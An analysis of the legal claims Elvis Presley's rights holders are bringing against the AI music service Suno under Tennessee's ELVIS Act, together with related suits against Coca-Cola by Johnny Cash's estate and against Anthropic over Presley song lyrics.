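Tennessee's legislature passed the ELVIS Act unanimously, and Governor Bill Lee signed it on 21 March 2024. It took effect on 1 July, adding voice to a 1984 law that protected a person's name, photograph and likeness. The act defines a voice as a sound that is "readily identifiable and attributable to a particular individual", whether it is the person's actual voice or a simulation. The plaintiffs also call the voice in their examples "readily identifiable".

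Vermeer noted that Congress has spent three years failing to pass an equivalent federal law, the NO FAKES Act, which would ban unauthorised digital replicas of a voice or visual likeness. Taylor Swift and Lionel Richie have instead tried to register trademarks for their voices, but experts expect this approach to face serious difficulties.

According to Hetzscholdt, the plaintiffs rely on three provisions of section 47-25-1105 of the Tennessee Code. The last column lists Suno's possible replies.

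| Provision | What it prohibits | How it might apply to Suno | Possible reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial use | Knowingly using a person's voice to advertise or sell goods or services without consent | Suno sells subscriptions to a service that imitates Presley | Suno did not use Presley's voice to promote the service |
| Distribution | Making a person's voice available to the public, knowing that the use is unauthorised | Suno delivers tracks sung in a simulated Presley voice | Suno did not know that a particular track resembled him |
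| Tools | Supplying technology whose primary purpose or function is to produce a particular, identifiable person's voice without permission | Suno's model can produce Presley's voice | The model's primary function is to make new songs |

The distribution provision fits the facts best because it covers simulated voices and does not require an advertisement. The main dispute would be about knowledge. Suno knows that it has no licence from Elvis Presley Enterprises, but it can argue that nobody at the company listens to each track before the user receives it. That argument is weaker for tracks it delivered after receiving the complaint and its examples. The plaintiffs may also have to show that sending a file to one user makes the voice available "to the public", which is easier for tracks that users share on Suno's website.

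The commercial-use provision is harder to apply because the imitation is usually the product itself rather than a way of advertising it. The plaintiffs would have a better case if Suno, or someone it paid, had promoted the service with a Presley imitation.

The provision on tools has attracted attention because it reaches companies that did not make the imitation themselves. When the act passed, the law firm Manatt concluded that liability could extend to companies that supply the underlying technology and to platforms that host the result, as 송 reported. But the words "primary purpose or function" limit the provision. An app designed to imitate Elvis's voice would plainly qualify. It is less clear that Suno's service would, because it produces polkas, advertising jingles and heavy metal, mostly in voices that do not resemble any particular person.

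The plaintiffs could ask the court to look at a narrower function, arguing that when a user enters Presley's name, the service's primary function at that moment is to produce his voice. They could also argue that "function" depends on what a tool does, so Suno's good intentions and name filters are not a complete answer. But judging function by a single use would make "primary" almost meaningless, because almost any flexible tool has one primary function each time it is used. Image editors and ordinary recording software would also be at risk.

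On the known facts, this is the weakest of the three theories, though evidence about actual use could change that. If Suno's records showed that a large share of users asked for famous singers, the plaintiffs could argue that imitation was a main function of the service. Even then, the act refers to a particular person, and requests for Presley would probably be a small part of the total.

### How Presley's rights survived his death

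When Presley died on 16 August 1977, it was uncertain whether anyone could inherit his publicity rights, and much of the law on the question comes from disputes about him. Within days, a company called Pro Arts was selling a memorial poster without permission from Factors, which held the licence for Presley merchandise. In *Factors v. Pro Arts* (1978), the federal appeals court in New York held that his right of publicity survived his death.

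The federal appeals court covering Tennessee disagreed two years later in *Memphis Development Foundation v. Factors*. A Memphis charity wanted to pay for a bronze statue of Presley by giving small pewter copies to donors. The court held that under Tennessee law nobody could inherit the exclusive right to profit from Presley's fame. In 1981 the New York court accepted that reading of Tennessee law and ruled against Factors.

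Tennessee's legislature reversed the result in 1984. Its law gives publicity rights to a person's heirs, or to whoever acquires the rights from them, for ten years after death. After that, the rights last until the owner goes two years without using them commercially. Presley's ten years ended in August 1987, so his statutory rights now depend on continued use. Elvis Presley Enterprises should be able to prove this easily for his name and image, which it uses to sell tickets and souvenirs at Graceland.

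Also in 1987, a Tennessee appeals court decided *State ex rel. Elvis Presley International Memorial Foundation v. Crowell*, a dispute between two charities over his name. The court held that his publicity rights had passed to his estate under the common law as well. Elvis Presley Enterprises can therefore bring a common-law claim alongside the statutory one.

The legislature added voice to the statute only in 2024, so Suno could argue that Presley could not have left his heirs a right that did not exist when he died. In *Shaw Family Archives v. CMG Worldwide* (2007), a federal judge in New York ruled against Marilyn Monroe's heirs on similar reasoning, holding that she could not have passed on by will a right that California created decades after her death. California's legislature then changed its law to reverse the decision's effect.

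Elvis Presley Enterprises has a good reply, because Tennessee's law gives rights directly to the heirs and successors of dead individuals, and it would be odd for an act whose initials spell "ELVIS" to exclude Presley. The company can also argue that the common-law right always covered his voice, although *Crowell* concerned his name. No court appears to have settled the point.

### Does copyright law override the voice claim?

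Section 301 of the federal Copyright Act preempts, or overrides, a state claim if the claim concerns the kind of material that copyright covers and the state right is equivalent to one that copyright already provides, such as the right to control copying.

The federal appeals court that covers California has treated imitating a singer's voice differently from using a recording of it. In *Midler v. Ford*, it let Bette Midler sue over an imitation because copyright does not protect a voice as such. In *Laws v. Sony Music* (2006), the singer Debra Laws objected to a Jennifer Lopez song that sampled one of her recordings under a license from Laws's label. The court held that copyright law preempted her claim because her objection was really to the use of a recording.

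Parts of the Presley complaint resemble Laws's claim. The plaintiffs wrote that Presley's identity "is stored on servers and harnessed by Suno". If they mean that Suno copied his recordings for training, the recordings' owner, probably Sony, could sue over that infringement. Their claim is much safer if they focus on new tracks with a synthetic voice that sounds like his.

To rely on section 114(b) against a record label, Suno has to say that its outputs contain none of the original recorded sounds. But the more convincingly it proves this, the more the Presley claim resembles Midler's rather than Laws's.

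Suno's stronger preemption argument is that Tennessee's ELVIS Act conflicts with section 114(b), under which a sound-alike does not infringe a recording. *Midler* concerned an advertisement, but the Act's distribution provision also covers voices on records. Read literally, it could stop a tribute singer from releasing a close imitation of Presley's "All Shook Up" even if the singer had paid for a compulsory licence to the song. Suno can argue that Congress chose to permit such imitations and that a state may not prohibit them.

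The plaintiffs can answer that section 114(b) only limits what a recording's owner can claim, and does not give imitators a defence against claims by others. The appeals court took a similar view in *Waits v. Frito-Lay* (1992), citing evidence that Congress had not meant to override publicity rights. That helps the plaintiffs in California. But *Waits* also concerned an advertisement, so a judge could follow it and still hesitate to enforce a state ban on sound-alike records.

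### Free speech and Elvis impersonators

The ELVIS Act exempts comment, criticism, scholarship, satire and parody to the extent that the First Amendment protects them. The exemption would probably cover a user who made Presley's voice sing a song mocking a politician, but probably not one who made a sentimental ballad and uploaded it as a lost Presley recording.

A New Jersey federal judge considered Presley imitations in *Estate of Presley v. Russen* (1981), a case about a stage production called *The Big El Show*. The judge thought the show mainly exploited Presley's likeness without adding anything of substantial value, so the First Amendment did not protect it. But he did not stop the show on publicity grounds, because the estate had not proved it would suffer irreparable harm. His preliminary order instead concerned the use of Presley trademarks.

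*Russen* supports the plaintiffs' claims over tracks that do little except imitate Presley. Suno can distinguish the case because the stage show presented a performer as Elvis, with his costumes and songs, whereas a Suno user may want a new song with a hint of 1950s rock and roll. The Supreme Court's only decision on the right of publicity, *Zacchini v. Scripps-Howard* (1977), does not settle the matter either. The Court let a human cannonball sue a television station that had broadcast his entire act, but Suno is not accused of replaying a whole Presley performance.

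Free speech may matter most if the plaintiffs win and the judge has to write an injunction. An order that barred every Presley imitation would also block parodies. Suno could ask for a narrower order, but satire may be much harder for software to recognise than a voice.

### Users, dates and the choice of Tennessee law

Suno may argue that its users, not the company, decide to imitate Presley. In California, it could base this defence on section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which protects online services from liability for information that someone else provides. Section 230 has an exception for intellectual property claims, but in *Perfect 10 v. CCBill* (2007) the federal appeals court that covers California limited the exception to federal intellectual property. Section 230 can therefore block a publicity claim under state law there. The federal appeals court in Philadelphia rejected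 that reading in *Hepp v. Facebook* (2021).

Suno would still have to show that the user provided the voice. When a user types lyrics containing "Elvis", Suno's model produces the sound. Section 230 normally doesn't protect a service that helps create the unlawful content, so the defence looks weak for tracks made from text. It would be stronger if a user uploaded a Presley recording and Suno only hosted it.

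The date of the ELVIS Act also limits the claim. The act took effect on 1 July 2024, almost a year after Suno launched its test version, and Tennessee's constitution forbids retrospective laws. The plaintiffs therefore probably cannot use the act's voice provisions against tracks that Suno delivered, or training that it did, before that date. They may try to cover that period with the common-law count. This defence does not cover later tracks, even if the model that made them had learned Presley's voice before the act took effect. The plaintiffs' October example dates from more than two years after the act took effect.

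A California court can apply Tennessee law. Federal judges hearing state-law claims follow the choice-of-law rules of the state where they sit, and California applies the law of the place where a dead celebrity was domiciled at death. Princess Diana's estate lost a publicity claim in *Cairns v. Franklin Mint* (2002) because she had been domiciled in Britain, which recognised no such right after death. Presley lived in Memphis, so the same rule leads to Tennessee law, which helps his successors. The rule probably also explains why they did not rely on California's statute for dead celebrities.

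Presley's domicile may determine whether his rights still exist, but not how far Tennessee can regulate. Suno, which operates from Massachusetts and has customers throughout the country, could argue that Tennessee cannot regulate a track made in Massachusetts for someone in Oregon. The plaintiffs can answer that the harm falls on property governed by Tennessee law, but their safest evidence would be tracks delivered to users in Tennessee. If the case moved to Massachusetts for convenience, the judge there would normally still apply California's choice-of-law rules to the state claims.

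### The Johnny Cash estate's suit against Coca-Cola

Johnny Cash's estate had already sued under the ELVIS Act over a human imitator. It filed the suit against Coca-Cola in Nashville in November 2025, over a national advertising campaign launched that August for the start of the college football season. The estate alleges that an advertising agency hired a Cash tribute singer to sound "as close as possible" to him, according to Bloomberg Law's *Johnny Cash's Estate Sues Coke Over Ad Seeming to Use His Voice* (2025). George Washington University's law school identifies the singer as Shawn Barker and the track as "Go the Distance".

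The Cash trust says it has licensed his voice only twice since he died in 2003, both times for Super Bowl advertisements, according to Newser's *Johnny Cash's Estate Is Suing Coca-Cola*. Those licences could help a court value his voice. The trust is seeking more than $75,000, but this is the minimum for many federal suits between parties from different states, so it is little indication of what the trust expects to win.

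The Cash case is simpler than the Presley case in two respects. Coca-Cola used the voice in an advertisement, the use that the commercial-use provision most clearly covers. If the allegation about the agency's instructions is true, the estate can also prove deliberate imitation without examining a model's training data or a user's prompt. Elvis Presley Enterprises has to show how a general service produced Presley's voice and what Suno knew.

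A ruling for Cash's estate could still help Presley's. Both singers died before Tennessee added voice to its statute, so the Nashville judge may have to decide whether the new protection applies to them, and how close an imitation must be before a voice is "readily identifiable". The decision would not bind the California court, and it could not settle what counts as a tool for producing someone's voice. The Cash suit does not appear to have produced a ruling on the ELVIS Act's meaning by early December 2026, so Vermeer's description of the act as "tested in court" goes too far.

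### The October suit against Anthropic

The suit against Anthropic involves Presley's songs but not his voice. A subsidiary of Authentic Brands Group filed it on 23 October 2026 with other companies and trusts, according to PayAuthors' *Elvis Presley's rights holders sue Anthropic over 274 songs* (2026). The plaintiffs allege that Anthropic trained Claude on the compositions and lyrics of 274 songs, and that Claude still reproduces them. This case and the Suno suit are both in the Northern District of California, and Richard Busch leads the plaintiffs' lawyers in each.

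The songs include "All Shook Up" and "A Little Less Conversation". The plaintiffs are asking for the statutory maximum, about $41 million, according to Bot Mutiny's *Elvis Presley Estate Licensor Sues Anthropic Over Songs* (2026). They also say Anthropic's safeguards against reproducing music are ineffective. Their broadest allegation, that Claude has produced infringing versions of "virtually every song from every catalog available on the internet", is rhetoric they could hardly prove, but they only need to prove copying of the songs they own.

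A Suno track can reproduce a song's lyrics and melody and imitate its singer all at once, which is why the Suno complaint contains claims that the October suit does not. Claude mainly writes text, so lyrics are the obvious output to look for. If it printed the words of "All Shook Up", the song's owners could object to the copying, but Elvis Presley Enterprises would have no imitation of Presley's voice to sue over.

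### Suno's response so far

Suno responded publicly to the November suit by saying that its product exists to help people create original music, "not to trade on anyone's name or likeness", Costa reported. In the Isbell case, it has told the court that there is nothing unlawful about asking for a song in a particular artist's style, according to 송. Suno may be right about style, but Elvis Presley Enterprises is suing over the use of Presley's voice.

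Suno does not appear to have answered the Presley complaint in court by early December 2026, and no judge appears to have ruled on it. A defendant normally has 21 days to respond after formally receiving a complaint, or 60 days from the plaintiff's request to waive formal delivery if it agrees to do so. If Suno accepted such a request in November, its first response may not be due until January 2027.
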